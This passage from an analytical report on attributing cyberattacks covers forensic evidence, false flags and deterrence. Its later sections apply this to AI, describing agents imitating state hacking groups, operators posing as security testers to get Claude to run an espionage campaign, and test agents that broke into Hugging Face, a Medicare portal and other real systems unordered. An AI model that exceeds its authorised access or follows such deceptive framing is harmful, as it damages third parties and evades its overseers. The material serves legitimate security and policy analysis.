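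In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) use the Moonlight Maze case to argue that attribution is a process of gradually reducing uncertainty rather than a technical problem that investigators either solve or don't. Investigators can often use logs and code to determine exactly how an intruder got in. They are less sure what the intruder wanted, and least sure who ordered the operation and why.

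How far investigators can trace an attack depends on their skill, the time they have and how careful the intruder was. It also depends on the damage, because governments and companies spend more on finding a culprit when the loss is large, and may not investigate an intrusion that seems harmless.

### Following the trail from machine to machine

Every packet of data on the internet carries the address of the machine that sent it. Senders can forge this address, but Clark and Landau pointed out in *Untangling Attribution* (2010) that forgery is useful for little except flooding a website with junk traffic. An intruder who wants a reply has to give an address that works. At the time, commercial services claimed to place at least 99 per cent of addresses in the right country.

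Investigators can often find the last computer an intruder used, but it usually belongs to somebody innocent. To trace the attack to its source, they need records from every computer the intruder passed through, and each may be in a country with different laws and little interest in helping. If three countries are involved and each has an independent 70 per cent chance of cooperating in time, the chance of following the whole trail is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. In 2004 intruders scanned four American military sites in six and a half hours and took large numbers of sensitive files, which apparently passed through Taiwan and Korea on their way to southern China.

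Mike McConnell, a former director of the National Security Agency, wanted to re-engineer the internet so that officials could trace an attack within milliseconds. One version of this idea would attach a personal identity to every packet, like a number plate on a car. Clark and Landau argue that this would not help against the most serious attacks, because the packets would identify the innocent owner of a hijacked computer.

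Spies and thieves leave one trail that saboteurs can avoid. Stolen files have to travel back to whoever wants them, and criminals have to collect their money, which is why Clark and Landau find "follow the money" surprisingly good advice even for crimes committed entirely online. A saboteur may need nothing back, and can then break off contact once the altered code is in place.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

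Programmers reuse their work, so shared code can link one operation to another, and the link is strong when the code is rare. Researchers were reasonably certain that the makers of Stuxnet also made Duqu, a spying program, because the two shared important components that were not widely available. Common hacking tools prove very little, and even rare ones can mislead if one supplier equips several groups. Rare code is hard to imitate while its makers keep it secret, but anyone who obtains a copy can plant it.

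Attackers also reuse servers and internet domains, because setting up new ones takes time and money. A rented server may leave billing and registration records, but a hijacked one leads investigators to its unsuspecting owner. This evidence can link a series of attacks and sometimes gives a physical location. But an attacker can fake it fairly easily by working through servers in another country or taking over another group's servers.

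Working habits are even easier to fake. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies. The officers' malware checked for instructions during business hours in Shanghai and paused at lunchtime, at night and on weekends. The security company CrowdStrike attributed another campaign to Russia because the attackers had prepared most of their software during the Russian working day. Such patterns suggest a salaried workforce and a time zone, but Shanghai shares its time zone with Singapore, Manila and Perth, and a patient impostor could work another country's hours.

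Language clues have much the same limits. Researchers at Kaspersky Lab suspected that native Spanish speakers had written a spying program called Careto, because its file names and an encryption key contained Spanish slang that a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use. That narrows the search to a few hundred million people, and a government that wanted to mislead investigators could hire a native speaker.

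Mistakes are better evidence because the attacker did not mean to leave them. A CrowdStrike researcher, Nathaniel Hartley, noticed that one intruder used the name "cpyy". Registration records connected the name to Chen Ping, whose online photo album included a folder labelled "office". Hartley used the buildings, military hats and equipment in the pictures to locate the headquarters of a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. Someone forging this trail would have had to build a false online life well before the investigation began. But Rid and Buchanan report that leading security companies disagree about how much such personal evidence is worth.

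The choice of target helps establish a motive. Stolen credit card numbers suggest criminals. In an operation revealed in 2014, a program searched computers for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which suggests an intelligence service. An attacker posing as another country can choose targets that suit that country's interests, but may then have to spend effort on targets it has no interest in itself. Target choice is a weak clue when many states share a motive, as they would for sabotaging a leading AI project.

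Intercepted messages and human informants can identify the people who gave the orders, which code almost never does. They are also harder to fake than code, though a rival that knows about a wiretap or an informant can use either to pass on false information. Few states collect enough of this material to rely on it, so Rid and Buchanan think attribution favours strong states over weak ones. It also favours strong states over private companies, however good their engineers are.

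Combining clues makes a case stronger only if the clues are independent. Suppose investigators start with a 25 per cent probability that Russia is guilty and find two clues, each three times as likely to appear if Russia is guilty as if it is not. If the clues are independent, the probability rises to 75 per cent. If both are language settings that one forger could have changed together, they count as a single clue and the probability rises only to 50 per cent. The photographs and informants in Moonlight Maze were valuable because they provided independent evidence, since a hacker who can fake a timestamp cannot also change the antennas on a building.

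The last step, linking a hacker to a government, may still be uncertain. *Honing Cyber Attribution* describes how states can hide their part in an attack by delegating it to outsiders. Investigators can also see a sponsor where there is none. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials discovering that a few local Shia activists had carried out the 2012 attack on Saudi Aramco. The officials might assume that Iran had sent the activists, even if the evidence did not support it, because they already expected Iran to be behind Shia opposition.

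### Knowing, proving and accusing

A government can be sure who attacked it but unable to convince anyone else. Clark and Landau explain that the standard of proof depends on what the government wants to do. A prosecutor has to identify a person and persuade a court. As one FBI agent told Clark and Landau, "you're not looking for a computer; you're looking for a person." An intelligence service only has to convince its own government which state was responsible, and diplomats can confront that state with evidence that would fail in court.

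Under international law, a state that has suffered a wrongful act may take countermeasures, meaning acts that would otherwise be illegal, but Eichensehr notes that it may take them only against the state responsible. The law does not specify whether a government must establish who was responsible before it uses milder and more common responses.

Governments often don't name their attackers, because an accusation can expose their sources and creates pressure to respond. If officials publish an intercepted call, the callers will change their phones, and if they quote an informant, the informant may be killed. US Secretary of Defense Leon Panetta avoided both problems in a speech in New York in October 2012. He said that the United States could locate its attackers and described the virus that had struck Saudi Aramco. A few paragraphs later, he mentioned Iran's growing efforts in cyberspace,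 without connecting the two. The press widely reported the speech as an accusation against Iran, although Panetta had not strictly made one and had offered no evidence.

Hints like this do little to persuade sceptics. The Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution* observes that states often base their claims on intelligence they will not share, which leaves lasting questions about how they reached them. Outsiders have good reason to ask, because they cannot tell how strong the secret evidence is and they know that the accuser may gain from blaming a rival. If Washington accused China of sabotaging an American AI training run and asked its allies to impose sanctions, the allies would have to take much of the case on trust.

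Security companies fill some of the gap. *Decentralized cyberattack attribution* (2019) finds that accusations from outside government tend to come sooner and contain more technical detail than official ones. The 2014 charges against the Chinese officers described the victims and the stolen files but gave less forensic detail than the security company Mandiant had published on the same unit 15 months earlier. Companies publish partly because dramatic reports attract customers, but other researchers can check their work.

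Rid and Buchanan want governments to publish more about cyberattacks. Detailed accusations are more credible, let outsiders correct mistakes and help other potential victims protect themselves. Exposure also temporarily disrupts the attackers. The operators of Careto shut it down within an hour of Kaspersky's report. After Mandiant exposed the Chinese unit, the unit's activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until almost 160 days after the report. But attackers learn from the mistakes that reports reveal, so each report may make the next investigation harder.

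### Five false trails

Baliga and colleagues open their article on deterrence with several real cases of error and deception. The table adds roughly how long each took to correct, based on the public record.

| Case | Apparent culprit | Actual source | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise, February 1998 | Iraq | Three teenagers in California and Israel | About three weeks |
| Hack of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), 2016 | Guccifer 2.0, supposedly a lone Romanian | Russian intelligence | None needed: Russia was already the main suspect |
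| Winter Olympics, 9 February 2018 | North Korea | The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency | About two weeks |
| Attempted break-in at the DNC, August 2018 | Russia | Testers working for Michigan Democrats | About two days |
| Spying in the Middle East, exposed in 2019 | Iran | Russian hackers using Iranian tools | Unclear |

Solar Sunrise came closest to causing serious harm. The United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq when intruders began taking data from its military computers through Abu Dhabi. Investigators blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were teenagers whose choice of route, combined with the approaching conflict, was enough to make Iraq look guilty, though they had not tried to frame anyone.

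The Guccifer 2.0 case is weaker evidence of failed tracing than Baliga and colleagues suggest. They write that the DNC hack was first attributed to Guccifer 2.0, a purported Romanian hacker, and later by American authorities to Russia. But *The Law of Attribution* (2018) dates the first public reports of Russian involvement to 14 June 2016, the day before Guccifer 2.0 appeared. The invented hacker was a cover story for an operation that CrowdStrike had already exposed. It still gave people who doubted the company another explanation until the American government formally accused Russia in October.

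At the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, the GRU disrupted computers during the opening ceremony and used North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was a believable suspect because it had hacked Sony Pictures in 2014. Yet within about two weeks, American officials told the Washington Post that Russia had done it. Kaspersky's researchers then found that the attackers had copied part of a file from North Korean malware. The copied part did not match the rest of the program, which revealed the forgery.

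The Russian hackers in the Middle East went further by using real Iranian tools, which would not contain that sort of mismatch, so the evidence that exposed them had to come from somewhere else.

In the 2018 false alarm, the DNC told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database before the midterm elections. As with Solar Sunrise, the victim suspected an enemy it already feared. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired people to simulate such an attack.

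Both of these mistakes ended quickly because the FBI could search homes in California and the Michigan party could admit what it had done. A foreign government that had sabotaged an AI project would not confess, and its offices would be beyond the reach of any police force. Three weeks would also be too long to correct a mistake in a military crisis.

### What incident databases leave out

A handful of well-known cases cannot show how often attribution succeeds. Egloff says in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at it and that, contrary to conventional wisdom, much of the significant activity has been attributed. Databases such as the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker and the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset collect cases. Researchers can use them to compare targets, suspects and public responses, but a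 success rate calculated from them depends heavily on which cases their compilers included.

The Council's tracker lists publicly known operations with suspected state sponsors, and the Dyadic dataset covers incidents between pairs of rival states. Neither includes attacks that nobody has linked to a government, so nearly every entry has a suspect. EuRepoC covers a wider range of attacks, including some by unknown attackers, which alone would lower its share of entries with a suspect.

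No database can include an operation that nobody has discovered. Suppose governments carry out 100 operations, victims discover 40 of them, and investigators name a government in 30. The attribution rate would be 75 per cent in a complete list of discovered operations and 100 per cent in a list restricted to suspected state operations, but the attackers' chance of being named would be only 30 per cent. The 60 undiscovered operations are likely to include the most careful work, and the kind of clandestine sabotage that worries AI companies would be among the hardest to find.

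Measured delays are biased in a similar way. If investigators solve half of all cases after one year and the other half after 11, the true average is six years. But if a database covers only attacks from the past five years, its solved cases will all be quick ones, with an average delay of one year. The sabotage program fast16 had no public explanation for more than 20 years, and for most of that time it would have been missing from any such calculation.

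A false flag that investigators never detect also distorts the record, because the database lists the attack under the wrong country and counts it as a successful attribution. The five cases above are known only because the truth came out. Entries that show no response may also be wrong, since a government may have retaliated in secret or complained in private.

### The Binance theft and its consequences

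On or about 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea on 31 October (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The bureau named a hacking campaign called TraderTraitor, which it had already blamed for stealing about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025.

Two days is extremely fast, especially since the thieves had destroyed tools and traces inside Binance's systems as they went. But they could not hide the money, because cryptocurrency transactions appear on public ledgers. The FBI published a list of addresses that held the stolen funds. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the thieves used about 12,000 digital wallets and moved funds to a new one every 25 seconds. Investigators also had years of experience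 with the same group.

Anyone can follow the money through the published addresses, but the addresses alone do not show who controls it. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who has long tracked North Korean hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes the stolen money to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. After that, people who think they are watching North Korea move the money are watching the launderers. Outsiders still have to trust the FBI, or the security companies that agree with it, for the link to Pyongyang.

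North Korea denied the accusation. Kim Yo Jong, the sister of its leader, called it "a trite provocation", according to *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack* (Kim and Kim, 2026). *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that she also described it as a grave violation of her country's sovereignty.

On the day of the FBI's announcement, President Trump said that the United States would talk to North Korea if it turned out to be responsible, according to The Korea Times' *Trump says US will talk to N. Korea* (2026). 배's Korean-language article *北·美 대화 변수된 北해킹… 독자제재 고민한 韓 셈법 복잡* (2026) contrasts Trump's caution with the FBI's certainty and reports speculation that he wanted to keep a summit possible. South Korea had been considering its own sanctions over North Korean hacking and now had to weigh them against the chance of talks. AsiaOne's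 *North Korea denies Binance accusation, refuses dialogue with Washington* (2026) reports that Kim Yo Jong said she saw "no need" for dialogue with Washington.

The practical response was to try to recover the money. Cryptocurrency platforms froze $2.7 billion, about 43 per cent of the total. Greig's *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (2026) reports that by 12 November the Justice Department had court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of it. Later that month, prosecutors began proceedings to take more than $1 billion (Casiano, *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto*, 2026). On 2 December, The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) reported what it called the first major recovery, of $28 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the amount stolen.

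Freezing the money is closer to deterrence by denial than to punishment, because it reduces what the thieves gain without otherwise penalizing North Korea. On these figures, about $3.6 billion remained out of reach. If Barnhart is right, the launderers also bore some of the loss from the freezes, although they may pay North Korea less for stolen funds next time.

Earlier accusations had not stopped the thefts either. Between the Bybit and Binance cases, the FBI blamed the same group for stealing nearly $300 million from another company, KelpDAO, in April 2026. The analysis company Chainalysis found that the average reported loss in North Korea-linked attacks on cryptocurrency firms rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. In the deterrence formula used earlier, the chances of detecting the attack and blaming the right state were each close to 1, but the penalty was far too small.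 Rid and Buchanan had warned in 2014 that states might stop fearing exposure if it had few consequences.

North Korea is unusual because it is already under heavy sanctions and has nuclear weapons, so other governments have few safe ways to punish it further. China and Russia have more trade to lose, but both also have nuclear weapons, and a president who wanted a summit or trade agreement with either would have the same reason to play down an accusation against it.

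### Whether the main obstacle is now technical or political

For large attacks that victims notice, the main obstacle is now political. Clark and Landau concluded in 2010 that attacks crossing national borders were a bigger barrier to deterrence than poor tracing tools. Since then, investigators have repeatedly identified the governments behind major operations, sometimes within days. It has been harder to decide how much evidence to publish and how to respond when the culprit has nuclear weapons or something the accuser wants.

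Quiet sabotage is still technically hard to trace. If sabotage made an AI company's training run fail, the company would have no stolen files or money to follow, and the saboteur might have cut contact with its systems months before anyone noticed. Intelligence agencies might not look for intercepts or informants until the company had shown that it was attacked.

The company could make tracing easier by recording every change to its training code on a separate system that an intruder in the main network could not alter. Engineers could then see when the code changed and from which account. That would give investigators a starting point, though the account might belong to an innocent employee.

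## Attacks carried out by AI agents and the evidence they leave

Security analysts often link attacks to a group through its habits, such as the tools it prefers and the order in which it uses them. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, and agents can now do most of the work of breaking into a network. How an agent operates depends more on its training and instructions than on the person in charge. This could make attackers harder to tell apart, and could let one group copy another without years of practice. But the computers an agent runs on may hold a fuller record of the attack than a human hacker would keep.

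### Agents told to imitate five state hacking groups

MITRE, an American research organisation, publishes profiles of known hacking groups, listing the techniques each has used. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) turned five of these profiles into instructions for AI agents. (An APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is a skilled and patient attacker, usually backed by a state.) Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 played all five groups.

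The agents attacked two test networks. The enterprise network imitated a technology company with about 20 machines, and an intruder who got into one machine could move fairly easily to others. The military exercise network had about 15 machines, divided between a healthcare provider and a government agency, with barriers between the parts. Each attacker faced an AI defender that had started work half an hour earlier. The defender was Opus 4.6 in half of the trials and a much smaller model in the rest. There was one trial for each combination of the five groups, two networks and two defenders, which made 20 trials of about six hours each.

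The attackers won all ten enterprise trials. They took over an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 defended and 9.8 when the smaller model did, and in three trials the defender never detected the attack. All ten military trials ended with the network held or in a stalemate, although in one the attacker took two machines after the defender's session had ended.

The layout of the network mattered more than the group the agent was imitating or the size of the defending model. Changing the default passwords on security tools, a form of deterrence by denial, was the most useful single measure.

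The military network may also have held only because time ran out. In earlier tests, an AI attacker with no opponent needed about 48 hours in total to take over the military network, compared with four hours for the enterprise one. Balassone and colleagues argue that longer trials would have made no difference, because the attackers were repeating themselves well before the end. Longer trials might make a difference with the stronger models released since.

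### What a match of 55 to 80 per cent means

Balassone and colleagues then compared the techniques the agents used in the enterprise trials with the published profile of the group they were imitating.

| Group | Sponsor | Techniques the agents used | Share found in the group's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR | 41 | 80% |
| APT28 | Russia's GRU | 45 | 71% |
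| APT41 | China | 42 | 64% |
| APT44 | The GRU | 42 | 60% |
| Lazarus | North Korea | 38 | 55% |

They conclude that people could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups, and in their subtitle they announce the "collapse" of attribution based on techniques, but their results support a weaker claim.

The percentages measure how much of the agents' behaviour appears in the profile, so they can be high even when an agent uses few of the profile's techniques. The agents used only 4 to 34 per cent of the profile's techniques that the test networks allowed. Balassone and colleagues write that the agents' traces bear "little resemblance" to their assigned groups.

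The agents also did many of the same things whichever group they were imitating. All 20 trials began with the same three common techniques for exploring a network and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten enterprise trials, the agents took over the defender's own security software, a technique that none of the five profiles describes. Differences between the groups appeared only in the later stages of successful attacks. An agent that mostly uses common techniques might match several profiles fairly well. A 71 per cent match with APT28 points to APT28 only if the same techniques match the other groups less closely, and the percentages do not include that comparison.

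If agents imitate a group well, investigators may blame that group and its government for an attack they did not carry out, and this error could start a conflict. Investigators cannot use this evidence to blame anyone if all agents look alike, which mainly protects the attacker.

No outside analyst had to name a culprit in the trials, so they did not show that anyone would make the first error. The agents never used custom malware, encrypted channels to their operators or methods of destroying evidence, all of which an analyst might expect from groups like these. The test networks were also isolated, so there was no evidence from rented servers, stolen funds, intercepted calls or informants.

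Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one attacking model and one software framework, and imitated five of the more than 140 groups in the catalogue. A preliminary test with a different framework reproduced the results for two of the five. The lead authors work for Alias Robotics, a security company that makes both the original framework and the smaller defending model, though the paper declares no competing interests.

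Better imitation would make a match in technique weaker evidence of who carried out an attack, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose investigators put the chance that Lazarus is guilty at 25 per cent before they find techniques that match its profile. If 60 per cent of Lazarus's attacks show such a match, compared with 5 per cent of other attackers', the chance rises to 80 per cent. If AI lets other attackers produce the same match 20 per cent of the time, the chance rises only to 50 per cent. An independent intercepted message that is six times as likely if Lazarus is guilty as if it is not would then raise the chance from 50 to 86 per cent. Attribution would depend more on intelligence sources and less on technique, which would add to the advantage that strong states already have.

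### AI in espionage and malware

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

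Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from exploration to attack. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent worked for one to four hours and an operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The operators got Claude to take part by saying they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

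Several of the clues investigators usually rely on are weaker in an attack like this. The group used mostly open-source tools, so it left little rare code that could link it to other operations. An agent can also work through the night, which hides its operators' office hours. People may still approve each step during a normal working day, but the times of those approvals are easier to find in the AI company's records than on the victim's network. The attack's speed, which reached several operations per second, showed that an AI was involved but did not reveal who was using it.

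Claude was also unreliable. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic published no evidence for its claim that the Chinese state was behind the group. Outsiders have to trust the company, much as they have to trust a government that cites secret intelligence.

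Other attackers have built AI into their malware. According to Balassone and colleagues, Google's threat intelligence group has identified at least five malware families, linked to APT28 and other groups, that use language models to write or disguise code during an attack. Google also documented the first case of AI developing an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. Malware that rewrites itself gives investigators less code to compare between attacks. But it has to get the new code from a model, and if a company hosts that model, the requests pass through the company's computers.

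### Records held by the company that hosts the model

A company that hosts a model can record what each account asks it to do. Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the 2025 campaign, banned the accounts and warned affected organisations. A victim's logs might have shown that somebody had broken in, but Anthropic could also see the instructions the operators gave the model and the false story they told it. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists more than 30 labelled actors under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, so such investigations have become fairly routine, at least for Anthropic.

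These records have limits as evidence. An account may be registered under a false name, and linking its user to a government requires the same outside evidence as linking a hacker to one. Anthropic can see only the use of Claude, so an attacker who divided the work among several companies' models would leave each company with only part of the record. The campaign's operators had already split their work into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

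An attacker can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines, where no outside company keeps a record. It may have to accept a weaker model. The earlier comparison of p × G with r × C shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose success is worth 10. A hosted model gives a 60 per cent chance of success and a 25 per cent chance of retaliation, while a private one gives 40 per cent and 5 per cent. If the attacker would lose 20 from retaliation, the hosted model is worth 6 − 5 = 1 and the private one 4 − 1 = 3, so the attacker should run its own. If it would lose only 4, the hosted model is worth 5 and the private one 3.8, so the hosted model is the better choice.

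Light penalties therefore encourage attackers to use the better model even though it is easier to trace. This may be why a state-sponsored group was willing to use an American company's product for spying. A state planning to sabotage a rival's most important AI project would expect a heavier penalty, so it would have more reason to run a model privately. The models available for private use are also improving, and in August 2026 OpenAI warned that open-source models would soon match the hacking abilities of its own.

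Even when records exist, the victim may not be able to get them. If a saboteur used Claude to attack OpenAI, Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, would hold the best evidence. A Chinese company whose model took part in an attack on an American laboratory would be unlikely to share its logs with the FBI, and American officials might not trust the logs if it did.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

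In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company did not know which model the agents used or who controlled them. It thought the attacker might have bypassed the safeguards of a hosted model or used an open-weight one. It reported the incident to law enforcement.

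The agents belonged to OpenAI, but neither company knew this at first. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later a security alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity by agents taking a cybersecurity test. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intruder took them. Its investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies connected the cases by comparing their evidence.

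OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed". The agents were supposed to solve difficult hacking problems in isolation, but they got onto the internet, shared what they found and looked for solutions on other companies' systems. Many already had the answer to their problem but kept going because they wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had reached it. Continuing did not improve their scores.

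Asking who benefited from this attack would not have helped investigators. No competitor or government gained from it, and the agents' motive made sense only to someone who knew what test they were taking. OpenAI could find that motive because its agents had written out much of their reasoning. One wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Human intruders rarely leave such a direct record of their thinking, but nobody outside OpenAI could have read this one without the company's help.

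Some confusion remained after the main culprit was known. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face had to correct its account on 30 July. An unknown third party had set up an outside system involved in the intrusion and labelled it CyberGym, the name of another cybersecurity test. The maintainers of the test that OpenAI was running had taken no part in OpenAI's deployment.

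### The Medicare breach and what Australia might have concluded

A month before the Hugging Face intrusion, someone asked an internal OpenAI agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

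Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct how news of the breach reached the government. Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) is the source for the last date in the table.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
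|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials hear of it | 92 |
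| 23 September | The prime minister tells the public | 96 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs. It then emailed an address for tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability", which may help to explain why the email took another nine days to reach senior officials. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the intrusion and its handling of the response.

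According to OpenAI's email, the agent ran commands on the server without a password, read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. If the agency had found the traces itself in July, they would have looked like the work of an intruder preparing to come back. If investigators had also learned of the failed attempt on the other health agency, they would probably have seen a campaign against Australia's health system. They would have suspected foreign intelligence services and criminals who sell personal data, and would hardly have considered that an American company's software had been asked to do research and had gone beyond that request.

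An internet address might have led them to OpenAI, or to a company that rents computers to it. But they could easily have concluded that a customer was misusing OpenAI's service, or that a hacker had taken over one of its machines, as in Lin's example of Karen's computer.

The consequences would probably have been worse between rivals. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's server, Chinese officials might have traced the intrusion to OpenAI, a leading American AI company they already had reason to watch closely. OpenAI could have told them truthfully that nobody had ordered the attack, but they would have had little reason to believe it, especially if the explanation came 83 days later.

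### How common unordered intrusions are

In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests for similar cases and found three in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth intrusion, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts with automated tools, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious. In all four cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet.

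Milder cases are more varied. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to escape the limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

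Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and judged that the effects were minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses, so outsiders cannot easily check that judgement.

Four serious cases in hundreds of millions of transcripts is a very low rate, though Claude probably had no opportunity to attack anyone in most of them. The figure also covers only one company, which looked carefully and published its findings, and a military laboratory or a small company using an open-weight model might do neither.

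Even rare accidents can reduce a victim's confidence about who ordered an attack. Suppose American officials are 75 per cent sure that China was behind an intrusion, and will retaliate if they are at least 70 per cent sure. If they then accept a 20 per cent chance that nobody ordered it, without changing how likely they think each suspect is relative to the others, their confidence in China's guilt falls to 60 per cent. They therefore don't retaliate, which protects China whether or not it is guilty.

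A guilty government would have a new excuse: it could blame an AI agent that acted on its own. Others might demand proof, as they would from Elbonia in Lin's warship example, and the agent's owner might have to show its instructions, actions and written reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to independently review its agents' behaviour. An intelligence service would be much less willing to admit outsiders, and it could alter the files before they arrived.

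An owner might also sincerely deny an attack that its agent carried out. The formal models of deterrence described earlier assume that an attacker knows whether it has attacked, but OpenAI did not know for weeks what its agent had done in Australia. If a government asked a rival's leaders whether they had sabotaged a failed training run, they might honestly deny it even though one of their agents was responsible. Threatening punishment cannot deter an attack that nobody decided to make, but it can give companies a reason to isolate and monitor their agents, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion.

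### AI as an investigator

AI has already made some investigations faster. An AI system that sorts security alerts helped Hugging Face notice its intruder. The company then used AI agents to study more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys, which took hours instead of days. Safeguards on hosted commercial models had blocked this work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers.

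This analysis established what the agents had done, but not who owned them. AI has been less reliable on the second question. Mezzi and colleagues, whose results Balassone and colleagues summarise, found that language models gave inconsistent and overconfident attributions, particularly when they had few labelled examples to learn from. Models do better at preparing the evidence. In another study that Balassone and colleagues cite, a system for finding attack techniques in written reports scored 82 per cent on a measure that combines accuracy and completeness. Balassone and colleagues also used AI to turn the logs of their own trials into reports, but a person checked each one and corrected misattributions.

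Overconfidence matters because governments require a certain level of confidence before they act. Suppose a model assigns 90 per cent confidence to its attributions but is right only 60 per cent of the time. A government that requires 70 per cent certainty, and believes the model, will punish the wrong party in two cases out of five. Officials could repeat the question to see whether the model's answer changes, but the model may make the same mistake every time.

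Attackers could exploit this weakness. Balassone and colleagues' agents learned to imitate hacking groups from MITRE's public profiles, and an AI investigator that learned from the same profiles would look for the features the agents imitate. Human analysts use the profiles too, but an intelligence agency also has unpublished details about its adversaries, which a false flag made from public information would be less likely to reproduce.

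A programmer's style can link a piece of malware to earlier work, but if an AI wrote the code, the style may reveal more about the model than about the person who used it. Balassone and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since five supposed groups running on one model behaved much alike. However, they tested no other attacking model, so they cannot show whether each model has a recognisable style.

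Identifying the model would help little if millions of people used it. It would help much more if only a few people could use it, as with the internal research model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. Identifying that model would have come close to identifying its owner, but investigators outside OpenAI would have had no known samples of the model's code to compare with what they found.

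## War games, surveys and simulated crises

The formal models described earlier assume that a victim retaliates once it is sure enough who attacked it. Real cases are too few and too secret to show how sure people need to be. So researchers have described invented attacks to members of the public, army cadets and members of parliament, and asked them how their country should respond. They have also run war games, in which teams make decisions as a crisis unfolds, and some now use language models to play the leaders.

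### Public support for retaliation

Scholars have mostly held either that the means of a cyberattack matter, so that people react less strongly to malicious code than to a missile, or that only the damage matters. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to uncertainty*, tested both ideas against a third, that people respond mainly to how covert the attack was. Their survey experiment varied whether the attack was physical or digital, how much harm it did, and the certainty and timing of the attribution.

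Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the damage. The certainty and timing of attribution affected it most. An AI company therefore could not assume that modest damage would keep the public from supporting retaliation. Its government would also face a trade-off between attributing an attack quickly and attributing it confidently, because investigators usually become surer with time, as they did with Stuxnet.

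The participants were members of the public answering a survey. Unlike officials, they did not have to live with the consequences of any retaliation they supported, or judge for themselves how much to trust the investigators.

Public opinion can still influence those officials. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment with British parliamentarians and American and British government employees. Public support made them significantly more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. If the suspected saboteur had nuclear weapons, fear of retaliation would weigh against public anger.

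### How cadets responded to deniable attacks

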